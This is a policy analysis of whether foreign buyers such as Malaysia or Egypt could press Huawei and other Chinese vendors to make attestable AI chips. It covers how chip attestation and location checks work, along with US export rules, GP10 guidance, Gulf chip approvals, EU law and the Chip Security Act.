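# Whether foreign buyers could push Huawei and other Chinese vendors to sell attestable AI chips

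## What an attestable AI chip is and how buyers could press for one

AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia, an American company, sells the largest share of them, and the US government limits exports of the most powerful ones, partly to keep them out of China. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics group, makes a competing line called Ascend and wants customers abroad. Some governments would like to buy from both the US and China.

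Malaysia may be one of the buyers that could press for an attestable chip. It already hosts American data centres, and in September 2026 its government was weighing Huawei chips for AI computing under its own control, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia weighs Huawei chips for sovereign AI, Bloomberg reports*. Huawei was also bidding to build AI data centres for Egypt, and Washington was assembling a counterbid. A buyer in this position may have to reassure a US partner, meaning the American government office, chip supplier or cloud company whose approval or cooperation it needs. It could tell Huawei that it will order only chips that can prove to an outside party that they are still in the agreed data centre and still run approved software. If Huawei complied to win the sale, a Chinese chip would gain a governance feature (a function that lets outsiders verify or limit a chip's location,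 ownership or use) through a customer's demand, without an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

An attestable AI chip can give parties other than its maker a cryptographically signed statement of its identity, firmware and settings, which they can check. This technique, called attestation, is already common. Google uses it to check for tampering with chips in its own data centres, and many online games use a related security chip to guard against cheating, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

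### How a chip proves what it is

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is a reference document on attestation from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. It names three roles. The attester is the device that makes statements about itself, the verifier checks those statements, and the relying party acts on the result, as a bank might when it refuses to transact with a computer in an unknown state. In the Malaysian example, the attester would be an Ascend chip and the relying party would be an American cloud company or licensing office.

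Nvidia's data-centre chips are a working example of attestation, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of those chips, describes the procedure in detail. In the factory, Nvidia burns a secret key into each chip and issues a certificate, a signed document stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia device. All the chip's signed statements depend on the secret key and the fixed code that runs before anything else, which together form the root of trust.

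When the chip starts, the fixed code loads and checks the next layer of firmware, the low-level software that operates the chip. The chip also measures the firmware by computing a hash, a short string that changes if even one bit of the firmware changes. It mixes its secret with these measurements to produce a second key, the attestation key, so altered firmware leads to a different key. The factory key then signs a certificate for the attestation key.

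The verifier sends the chip a random number it has never used before. The chip puts the number in its report and signs the report with the attestation key. Without this number, a dishonest operator could record one good report, change the firmware and replay it for years. An Nvidia report contains 64 measurement records covering things such as firmware and configuration, along with data identifying the driver and firmware versions.

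To check the report, the verifier first follows the chain of certificates from the chip up to Nvidia's root certificate, using its own copy of the root in case someone has tampered with the one on the machine. It then checks with an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any of them. Finally, it downloads the reference values for that driver and firmware version from another Nvidia server and compares them with the measurements. Any mismatch means the chip is not in the expected state.

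Nvidia supplies the keys, the revocation list and the reference values for attesting its AI chips. If Huawei used the same design, attestation would depend on Huawei for all three, and anyone who kept a copy of the factory keys could sign false reports. If Huawei also ran the verifier, an American relying party would learn only that Huawei vouches for its own product. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists as an obstacle to on-chip verification that the verifying party may not trust the companies that designed and manufactured the chip, especially between the United States and China. An attestable Ascend chip would need some outside check on how Huawei makes the keys and on what the approved firmware does.

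### What attestation leaves unproved

A valid attestation report shows that a particular genuine chip is running particular firmware with particular settings, but not where the chip is. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) therefore treats location verification as a separate mechanism.

The usual way to locate a chip is to time its answer to a challenge from a server. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away by fibre. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (Burga) puts the precision at tens to hundreds of miles, enough to tell one country from another in many cases. Nvidia has developed software that estimates location from response delays, and Tom's Hardware reported that customers install it themselves. Nvidia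 describes its fleet-monitoring service as optional and says that its chips contain no tracking hardware or kill switch.

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, warns that cheats could use proxies and artificial delays to defeat the method. But added delay can only make a chip look farther away than it is, and a proxy beside the server cannot sign the answer without the chip's key. The warning matters more if the test relies on internet addresses or someone has extracted the key. CSIS also points out that some data centres stay offline on purpose and that operators rarely run every chip at once, so a chip's failure to respond is weak evidence of smuggling. Burga treats it as a useful alarm. That reading suits a single national data centre with a fixed reporting schedule better than a cloud company with chips on several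 continents.

A chip's purpose is harder still to verify. In CSIS's example, a chip in Singapore could serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor. Extra features can record how much computation a job used, or which model ran, inside a sealed part of the chip that keeps the data private. Those records narrow down the possible purposes but don't settle which one is correct. Aarne and Petrie (2025) explain in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a program that searches code for weaknesses does the same computation for a defender and an attacker, who differ in what they do with the result.

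The chip's owner can also attack it physically. CNAS noted that manufacturers do not typically design commercial versions of these features to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access, and estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to harden them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that makers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, so a serious one could mean replacing millions of chips.

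### Huawei and the other Chinese vendors

Huawei's main AI chip of 2026 is the Ascend 950. It comes as the 950PR, designed for processing a user's input to a model, and the 950DT, which has faster memory and which Huawei scheduled for the last quarter of the year. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the 950DT has roughly half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, and that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly runs finished models on Ascend chips, as Lim (2025) wrote in Fortune. It reportedly abandoned an attempt to train a new model on them because of unstable performance and slow links between chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply*.

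Some evidence suggests that an Ascend chip could be made to support attestation. *Ascend-CC* (2024) presents a working design for confidential computing, which shields data even from the machine's operator, on the older Ascend 910A. The design caused little slowdown and needed no changes to the AI software. However, it is a research project and does not show whether the chips Huawei sells can produce signed reports for outsiders.

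Several other Chinese companies could receive the same request:

- Cambricon, which grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, designs accelerators for data centres.
- Hygon makes accelerators and also server processors descended from an AMD design, which already offer encrypted virtual machines, a close relative of what attestation requires.
- Moore Threads, whose founder came from Nvidia, makes graphics processors for AI as well as for games.
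- Biren and Enflame are Shanghai companies that specialise in data-centre AI chips.
- Alibaba designs chips through its unit T-Head, largely for its own cloud.
- Baidu does the same through Kunlunxin.

A smaller vendor might value a foreign government's order more than Huawei would, but all the Chinese vendors have a protected market at home. MERICS's *Domestic substitution in AI chips* describes how Beijing is directing Chinese companies to use domestic chips and subsidising the energy of data centres that do. A foreign buyer who threatens to walk away therefore has less leverage.

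### US export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, has required licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It also keeps the Entity List, a register of firms to which nobody may send goods under American jurisdiction without a licence, including many goods made abroad with American technology. BIS put Huawei on the list in 2019, and by October 2025 about 160 of the listed entities had links to Huawei, according to RUSI's *Huawei's ‘Spare Tyre 2.0’ and the Limits of US Sanctions*. Cambricon, Hygon, Moore Threads and Biren are also listed. The list covers sales to these firms, but buying from them can fall under General Prohibition 10, which bars dealing in an item when one knows that an export violation has occurred or will occur with it. BIS applied that rule to Ascend chips in guidance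 of May 2025, as Lichtenbaum explained in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025). The rules for third countries change quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended some form of AI chip restriction to all but 18 countries, and in May the Trump administration withdrew that rule, calling it overly complex and harmful to diplomatic relations, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

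### Where the idea comes from

Researchers first proposed trading chip security for market access with American vendors in mind. CNAS suggested that the Commerce Department promise chip firms future access to export markets if they built in a specified set of security features. Burga turned this idea into draft rule text. Under the January 2025 rule, a firm in a partly restricted country could receive the equivalent of 1,700 H100 chips a year without a licence. Burga would have cut that limit to 200 in countries with a high risk of smuggling, but kept it at 1,700 for chips with certified security features. O'Gara and colleagues added that reliable location reports could let users in countries that are neither adversaries nor close allies of the United States keep buying chips.

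Aarne and Petrie expect many users in restricted countries to want verifiable proof that they comply with their export licences. The companion report *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends that governments create demand for such features through export rules, data-centre security standards and their own high-security purchasing. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that adoption is a bigger obstacle to hardware governance than technical feasibility, and that manufacturers who adopt it would be rewarded with wider market access. Gomes also proposes that bodies such as the African Union, ASEAN or Mercosur run regional attestation authorities, which would give buyers control over some of the checking. The manufacturers Gomes names are Nvidia, TSMC, Intel and AMD, and nobody appears to have published a detailed version of the argument for Huawei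 or any other Chinese vendor.

Washington can reward Nvidia directly for making attestable chips by widening a licence. It offers Huawei no such reward, so Huawei's incentive has to come from a buyer that keeps its American supplies and then orders from Huawei. CSIS also warns that built-in controls push customers towards suppliers that look neutral. It cites Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter partly out of concern about US control through its software. A government that turns to Ascend chips to escape American conditions will not ask for attestation. The buyers who might ask are those that want both suppliers and fear losing the American one.

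### The six conditions

For buyer pressure to work, all of the following must hold.

1. Buyers need proof, because a US partner wants to know about their Chinese chips and will not settle for written assurances.
2. The US partner accepts proof about a Chinese chip and does not reject the chip whatever it can show.
3. Buyers make the feature a term of purchase that they can check.
4. The sales repay the vendor for the engineering work and for opening its product to outsiders.
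5. Beijing permits Chinese companies to sell chips that report to foreigners.
6. The feature reaches enough chips to matter. An export version, a variant that the vendor sells only abroad, could satisfy one small order and change nothing else.

The six conditions may each look likely while remaining unlikely to all hold. If, for illustration, each had a 70 percent chance and they were independent, the chance that all six hold would be 0.7 to the sixth power, or about 0.12. For an even chance overall, each would need a probability of about 0.89.

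The conditions are not independent, so the correct calculation multiplies the probability of each one given that the earlier ones hold. If Washington accepted attested Chinese chips, more buyers would have a reason to demand the feature and orders would grow. If the first two conditions each have a probability of 0.7, and the other four each have 0.9 once those two are met, the combined probability rises to about 0.32. Dependence can also lower the odds, since open American enthusiasm for the feature might make Beijing more suspicious of it. Six conditions that each have a probability of 0.7 could all hold with a probability anywhere from zero to 0.7, depending on how they are related.

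The total also doesn't show which conditions are weak. Six conditions at 0.7 give about 0.12, but so do five at 0.9 and one at 0.2. In the second case, work on the five strong conditions would achieve little, and raising the total would depend almost entirely on the weak one.

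## What buyers must already show to get American AI technology

A buyer has no reason to ask Huawei for an attestable chip unless a US partner demands proof about the buyer's computing. Buyers of American AI chips already have to prove a lot, mostly with documents about owners, customers and destinations. How much depends on where they are, who owns them and who rents their computers.

### The US licence rule

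Until November 2026, the United States enforced its AI chip export rule much more narrowly than it was written. The Export Administration Regulations required a licence to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere, under a requirement that remained from the Biden administration's rule of January 2025. BIS acknowledged in July 2026, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, that it enforced this requirement only for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 of the regulations, except a few close partners, and for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 those that raise concerns about missile technology, and D:5 those under a US arms embargo, including China.

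The ownership test also applies to a company's foreign branches. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed this in May and dated the requirement to November 2023. A Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore needed a licence for Nvidia chips that a Malaysian company could buy without one.

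BIS had held since 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). American export controls therefore did not stop a foreign data centre from renting Nvidia chips to a Chinese company that could not have bought them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed that gap on 19 November 2026 with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect immediately, and BIS is collecting comments until 19 January 2027. It also replaced the unenforced worldwide requirement with a shorter list of destinations. Exporters need a licence for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and now also for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that chips will be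 diverted. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. In the rule, BIS calls the chips "Super Intelligence" items, using the administration's new term for AI.

The rule's other main control applies worldwide and depends on who a data centre's customers are. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing to companies based in, or owned from, Macau or a D:5 country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a US measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Operators must combine the totals for sites that work as one system.

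The control also applies after delivery. A data centre that bought its chips for local customers and later signs a large Chinese customer needs a licence at that point, even if it took no part in the original export. Operators that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements are open to challenge, and expects industry to comment on the threshold and the method of adding up sites.

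In practice, the exporter applies to BIS and collects evidence from the buyer about its owners, who will use the chips and where they will be installed. US export law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking. BIS now expects data centres and exporters to investigate their customers' owners, including indirect ones. None of these checks requires the chip to produce a signed statement.

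Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation of US export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. BIS can also impose civil fines, cut a company off from American goods or put it on the Entity List. Under the November rule, Commerce will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the export control system.

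### The Gulf

In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed two Gulf companies to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, or the equivalent. They were G42, an AI group in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) with close ties to the country's rulers, and Humain, Saudi Arabia's AI company. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says the approvals are conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promises that officials will monitor compliance. It does not list the requirements, so another government that wanted to copy the arrangement could not tell from the announcement whether it involved signed reports from chips, inspections or ordinary paperwork.

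The approvals covered far fewer chips than the companies wanted. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that 35,000 chips are enough for one 100-megawatt data centre, whereas G42 had sought 100,000 a year and Humain had advertised 600,000 over three years. By July 2026 G42 had received only a first batch. Commerce reportedly also waited for the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges, so technical safeguards were not the only condition.

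G42 presents its compliance framework, the Regulated Technology Environment, as a way to keep American chips within US export terms. Public descriptions of the framework are general, and it is not an American legal standard. Private US partners can also set terms, as Microsoft did in an earlier arrangement. When it invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the two companies signed a binding assurance agreement on security and responsible use, developed in consultation with the US and UAE governments. G42 had by then promised to remove Huawei equipment from its systems.

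The July 2026 rule replaced case-by-case licences for much of the UAE with a list of approved buyers. BIS moved the country out of groups D:3 and D:4 and into A:5, which contains many of Washington's long-standing allies, but kept the licence requirement for advanced AI chips unless the recipient and all end users have approval. Three kinds of buyer have it:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, though not state-owned companies or government contractors.
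- G42 and its subsidiary Core42.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

Other companies can ask BIS to add them. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the National Security Adviser. BIS weighs American security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's record and ability to comply. The rule sets no technical test. BIS expects the whole change to save only about 50 licence applications a year, which suggests a small number of large buyers account for most of the trade.

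The approval for G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts first. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply like anyone else to keep their status. According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. That would give Washington more legal control over the company without adding any new feature to its chips.

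Just Security mainly criticized the rule for letting G42 buy without the security conditions that Commerce had attached to the earlier shipments. It also saw no new security commitments from the UAE and no concession on its relations with China. BIS defended the change by pointing to military and commercial ties with the UAE, the country's own export controls and the American export control officer stationed there. Both accounts are compatible with the conclusion that a buyer with enough political standing can get chips on easier terms than technical safeguards alone would earn it.

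The critics' fear that Chinese companies could freely rent computing in the UAE has since become less pressing. They were worried because the limits on such access had been part of the licences. But BIS had said in July that approval does not override the end-use and end-user controls in part 744 of the regulations, and it placed the November data-centre control in that part. On that reading, G42 needs a licence to supply a Chinese company with computing above the threshold. It would have to know its customers and be able to show how much computing each one uses.

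Saudi Arabia got no such list. It remains in group D:4, so Humain still needs licences and must meet their conditions. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to seek the UAE's terms. Egypt, where Huawei has been bidding to build data centres, is also in D:4 and would need a licence for advanced American chips. For now, Saudi Arabia and Egypt therefore have more reason than the UAE to offer Washington something new.

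### Southeast Asia

Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand went directly from light controls to a licence requirement. BIS exempted companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, provided that the exporter reports the transactions. An American cloud company can therefore still bring chips into its Malaysian data centres without a licence, while a Malaysian-owned company needs one. A government that wants to control its own AI computing faces more paperwork than the American company it might otherwise rent from.

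Malaysia's response has been mixed. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-centre operators to comply with the US rules (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). The country has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, so losing American supplies would be expensive. On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026).

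Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit under its own Strategic Trade Act to export, transship or transit a high-performance AI chip of American origin. Traders must also notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead. These duties begin when a chip is about to leave, so the ministry does not learn from them which chips have entered the country or whether they are still there.

Within two weeks of the American rule, Johari told parliament that his officials could not easily enforce the new controls because they lacked proper records of chip customers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reported that he asked Washington for the importers' names so that Malaysia could prevent them from re-exporting the chips. The government was already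 investigating alleged re-exports and planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington officially communicated its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

Malaysia is perhaps the clearest case of a buyer that needs better proof. Regular signed reports from chips, with location checks, would give its ministry the register it lacks and let Washington test claims that chips had not been moved without relying on an importer's word. But the chips at issue are Nvidia's, and Nvidia already has working attestation. Malaysia could solve most of this problem by requiring operators to turn attestation on and report to the ministry, without asking Huawei for anything.

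### Europe

Buyers in most European countries need no US licence for AI chips, because these countries are outside the D groups or count as close partners. BIS has not named any EU country as a diversion risk. The January 2025 rule would have exempted only ten EU members and capped sales to others, such as Poland and Portugal, but its formal repeal in November 2026 removed those caps. European subsidiaries of Chinese companies still need licences, and European cloud companies with large Chinese customers fall under the new data-centre control, like cloud companies elsewhere with such customers.

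EU law requires a different kind of proof, mainly from the manufacturer. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 applies to nearly all products with digital elements that connect to a device or network, whoever makes them. Manufacturers must assess a product's security risks, protect its software and settings against tampering, fix vulnerabilities during a support period and keep technical documents showing that they have done so. Importers must check that the manufacturer has complied. The act set September 2026 as the start date for reporting actively exploited vulnerabilities and December 2027 for most other duties. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

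A Huawei accelerator sold in the EU would ordinarily fall under the act, one of the few existing laws that require evidence about a Chinese AI chip. That evidence goes to European market authorities and concerns whether the product is secure. An importer could comply fully and still be unable to tell an American partner where the chip is or what it has computed. The act's requirement to protect firmware against tampering overlaps with the groundwork for attestation, so a vendor that prepared for the European market would already have done some of the engineering.

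The other European instrument is a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that the European Commission proposed in January 2026. It would let the EU designate high-risk suppliers from countries of concern and keep them out of key systems in critical sectors. Mobile operators would have to remove such suppliers' components within three years of designation. The European Parliament and the member governments must still agree to the proposal. If it passes as proposed, attestation would help Huawei little in Europe, because designation would depend largely on a supplier's home country and owners, which even an accurate signed report would not change.

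### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill, is the closest the United States has come to requiring chips that can prove their location. Its first version, introduced in May 2025, would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version, which *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes at length.

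Under that text, Commerce would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent to or moved within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to reliably verify, "to the maximum extent practicable", whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Response-time checks would qualify, as would periodic audits or stocktakes at the buyer's site. Commerce would choose among the options and could require only one.

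If Commerce chose response-time checks, every foreign operator of American chips would have to keep them online and responding to the checks, and governments would soon have experience with the kind of report they might ask Huawei for. Audits would not give them that experience, because a buyer could comply with a locked room, a list of serial numbers and an inspector's signature. Rehman, who has no legal training and calls the post a quick reading, objects that audits at regular intervals give cheats time to move chips back or hide the evidence, and compares them unfavourably with short-notice nuclear inspections. The objection is sound for audits on a regular schedule, but the bill's wording does not prevent Commerce from making inspections unannounced.

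The bill's fate depends on the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July 2026 members of Congress moved to add to it three export control measures aimed at China, and Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). In November Rehman described the Chip Security Act as part of the negotiations, with a final text due in December.

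On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills that would tighten restrictions on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Political Wire, quoting Politico, did not name the bills. Scott's support improves their odds as a group, but it would be a mistake for buyers to plan purchases as if the Chip Security Act were settled law.

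Industry groups oppose the bill, partly because they dispute whether chip tracking can work. Nvidia's private position seems to differ from the industry's public one. Newsroom America relayed a November 2026 report by MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had told Bill Foster, a House sponsor, that the tracking requirements were technically doable. Nvidia's own software for estimating location from response delays also suggests that they are. It is harder to say how well tracking would withstand an owner determined to defeat it. CNAS estimates that hardening such features against physical attack would take longer than the year the bill allows. Companies could still meet that deadline because the bill requires only techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment. The first generation of tracking would therefore probably catch careless smugglers more often than well-funded ones.

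### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump also created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025 to promote complete packages of American AI technology abroad, including chips, servers, cloud services, models and applications. American-led groups of companies propose the packages and name the countries they want to sell to. The Commerce Department selects the proposals that will receive federal help, which can include loans and guarantees.

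The security requirements apply mostly to the sellers. Each proposal must describe how the companies will secure their AI models and systems, and who will build, own and operate the data centres. It must also comply with US export controls and end-user policies. A foreign government that accepts a package would therefore face the same licence rules as before, with the consortium supplying much of the evidence. The order did not require attestation or oblige buyers to disclose their other AI equipment. There is little evidence of what the programme has delivered.

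The order's stated aim is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI technology from American adversaries, and this does matter for a country that wants both American and Chinese suppliers. An official running the programme with that aim in mind would see a purchase from Huawei as a lost sale, even if the buyer proved that the chips were used safely.

### Proof about Chinese chips

These duties all attach to a product, an owner or a customer, and only the European one clearly covers a Chinese chip as such.

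| Duty | What someone must show | Who receives the proof | Does it ask about Chinese chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US licence, for example in Malaysia or Saudi Arabia | Owners, end users and location | BIS, through the exporter | Not in the published rules, though a licence could add it |
| UAE list of approved buyers | Ability to comply and past record | Commerce, with the State Department and National Security Adviser | Not in the published rule, though officials could weigh it |
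| Data-centre control, worldwide | Which customers have Chinese owners, and how much computing they get | BIS | No duty to prove how they are used |
| Malaysia's permit | Planned movement of US-origin chips | Malaysian trade ministry | No |
| Chip Security Act, if passed | That nobody has diverted an exported chip | Commerce | Not designed for them |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | That a product is secure | European authorities | Yes, for products sold in the EU |

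The data-centre control comes closest to creating a practical need for attestable Chinese chips. Suppose a Malaysian operator has Nvidia chips in one hall and Ascend chips in another, and rents computing to a Chinese company. It would want to show BIS that the company stays below the threshold on the American chips. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing that serves such customers from the rest. Signed usage records from the Ascend hall could support the claim that the customer's work runs there. But records from the Nvidia hall would show directly who used the American chips, and the operator can produce those without Huawei's help.

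The main uncertainty is whether unpublished terms restrict Chinese equipment in the same facility or network as American technology. Commerce never published its requirements for G42 and Humain, and cloud companies seldom publish their contracts. G42's promise to remove Huawei hardware suggests what such a restriction might look like, and removal is easier to check than continued use under supervision. The published rules have no procedure for keeping the hardware and proving how it is used, so a buyer has to ask its licensing officer or cloud partner whether they would accept that.

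Under the rules in early December 2026, the Malaysian operator could meet every published American requirement for its Nvidia hall without reporting what the Ascend chips next door were computing. The Ascend hall could still be a legal problem under General Prohibition 10, because that rule concerns how the chips were made, which a signed report on their location and firmware would not show.

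## Would Washington accept a Chinese chip that can prove how it is used?

Washington probably would not accept such a chip under the rules of December 2026, because the American legal objection to Ascend chips concerns how Huawei gets them made. A signed report about a chip's firmware or location would not address that objection, which BIS set out on 13 May 2025 in guidance applying General Prohibition 10 (GP10) to Chinese AI chips.

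### From American tools to a ban on use

Under the foreign direct product rule, US export controls reach some goods made abroad if their makers used American technology or equipment derived from it. BIS reasons in its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) that China's advanced AI chips were probably designed with American software, made with machines derived from American technology, or both. It therefore treats the chips as subject to US law even if they never pass through the United States. BIS also gives a second reason, which is that a company with a special marking on the Entity List may have made, bought or ordered the chips.

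To make a chip, the designer sends its files to a factory, which sends finished chips back to the designer or seller. BIS thinks it highly probable that these transfers needed a licence. If nobody obtained the licences, the manufacture broke US rules, and GP10 bars anyone who knows this from buying, selling, financing, storing, using or servicing the chip. Awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge, so anyone in the industry has that knowledge from the guidance. Lichtenbaum, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, compares the guidance to a letter telling a whole industry that it needs a licence.

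A Malaysian ministry could therefore break the rule by switching on an Ascend 910C, even if it kept the chip in the agreed building and ran only hospital software on it.

BIS had used the same method on aircraft. Until 2022 it mostly applied GP10 to companies that had disclosed their own illegal exports. After Russia invaded Ukraine, BIS published a list of planes that had flown to Russia or Belarus in apparent violation of US controls, and warned that anyone who serviced them risked penalties. The list grew to hundreds of aircraft. An airliner needs fuel, parts and mechanics at foreign airports, whose operators fear losing American business, but a chip in a government data hall needs electricity and perhaps Huawei's engineers, neither of which Washington controls. The threat would deter a buyer mainly because the buyer wants other things from the United States, such as Nvidia chips.

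### Which chips and which buyers

The guidance applies to people and companies anywhere. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) points out that BIS needs no American connection beyond the US technology it believes went into the chip. It also notes that BIS can put a foreign company on the Entity List for acting against US interests even if the company has broken no US law. A buyer with a good legal argument against the guidance would still risk being listed.

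BIS named three chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and called the list illustrative. The presumption also covers any chip, wherever it is made, that meets the thresholds of US control category 3A090 and comes from a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

The Ascend 950 almost certainly qualifies, although it is not one of the three. The main threshold in 3A090 is a total processing performance of 4,800, and the 950DT scores roughly 8,000 if it has about half the performance of an Nvidia H100, as Epoch AI estimates. Comparable data-centre chips from Cambricon, Hygon, Moore Threads and other Chinese vendors fall under the same presumption. A vendor could avoid the presumption by selling a much slower chip, but GP10 would still apply to anyone who knew of a violation connected with that chip.

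Huawei's bid in Egypt included both groups. It offered 1,408 chips from the 950 series for training AI models and 600 more that could be the same chips or the older 910B, according to TNW's *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling* (2026). It is not known whether American officials raised the legal risk with Cairo.

BIS changed its public description of the guidance within days. Its first press release said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. Beijing complained that this undermined the trade talks the two governments had just held in Geneva, The Japan Times reported. The later version, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), says only that the guidance alerts industry to risks.

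China's commerce ministry replied that the substance had not changed, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported. The ministry was right about the law, since BIS still warns in the guidance that unauthorised use can bring fines, prison or the loss of export privileges. But the edit does suggest that Washington will state the rule more quietly when it wants something from Beijing.

The legal basis also survived in November 2026, when BIS repealed most of the Biden administration's AI chip rule but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product provision for advanced chips. Morrison Foerster describes this as a major development.

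### Why the usual permissions do not help

US export law contains many licence exceptions, which allow certain shipments without applying for a licence, but none of them applies under GP10. Chan Robles' *Title 15*, an older copy of the regulations, already contains that restriction, and Crowell & Moring confirm that a company would need a separate waiver.

The existing waiver is a poor fit. Lichtenbaum describes it as part of the procedure for voluntary disclosures, in which a company admits an illegal export, stops dealing with the goods and asks BIS's enforcement office for permission to resume. A ministry planning to buy 2,000 chips would instead be asking that office to approve a violation in advance.

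A buyer can also try to rebut the presumption. BIS tells buyers to confirm with the supplier that somebody had authorisation to send the production technology to the factory and to send the chip back. Huawei is very unlikely to have either authorisation, and truthfully naming the factory and machines it used would help BIS find its suppliers.

However, BIS will not take action against someone who obtains a chip solely to analyse or evaluate its technical capabilities, for example by destructive testing. An American laboratory could therefore probably examine whether an Ascend chip's signed reports are sound, but it would have much less protection if it then checked reports from a working data centre.

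### A signed report answers a different question

The GP10 question is whether the chip's makers had American permission, and no measurement taken after manufacture is relevant to that. Attestation could even weaken the buyer's legal position, because a certificate proving that a processor is a genuine Ascend 910C also proves that it belongs to a class of chips BIS presumes to be illegal.

Seeking attestation may itself be prohibited. Lichtenbaum notes that a companion provision forbids negotiations to facilitate dealings that GP10 bars, which could include discussing a reporting feature with Huawei as part of an order. BIS officials have also told industry groups that they would see a GP10 issue in most activities connected with these chips, including updates to software that supports them. On that reading, an American company that maintained verifier software for Ascend chips might be servicing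 them. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis for such a broad reading unclear, but few companies would risk a violation to test it.

Lichtenbaum advises American firms to find out whether their customers have Chinese AI chips and, if so, to get confirmation that the chips comply with US rules. A cloud company following that advice would ask a Malaysian operator about the chips' origin and might ask nothing else.

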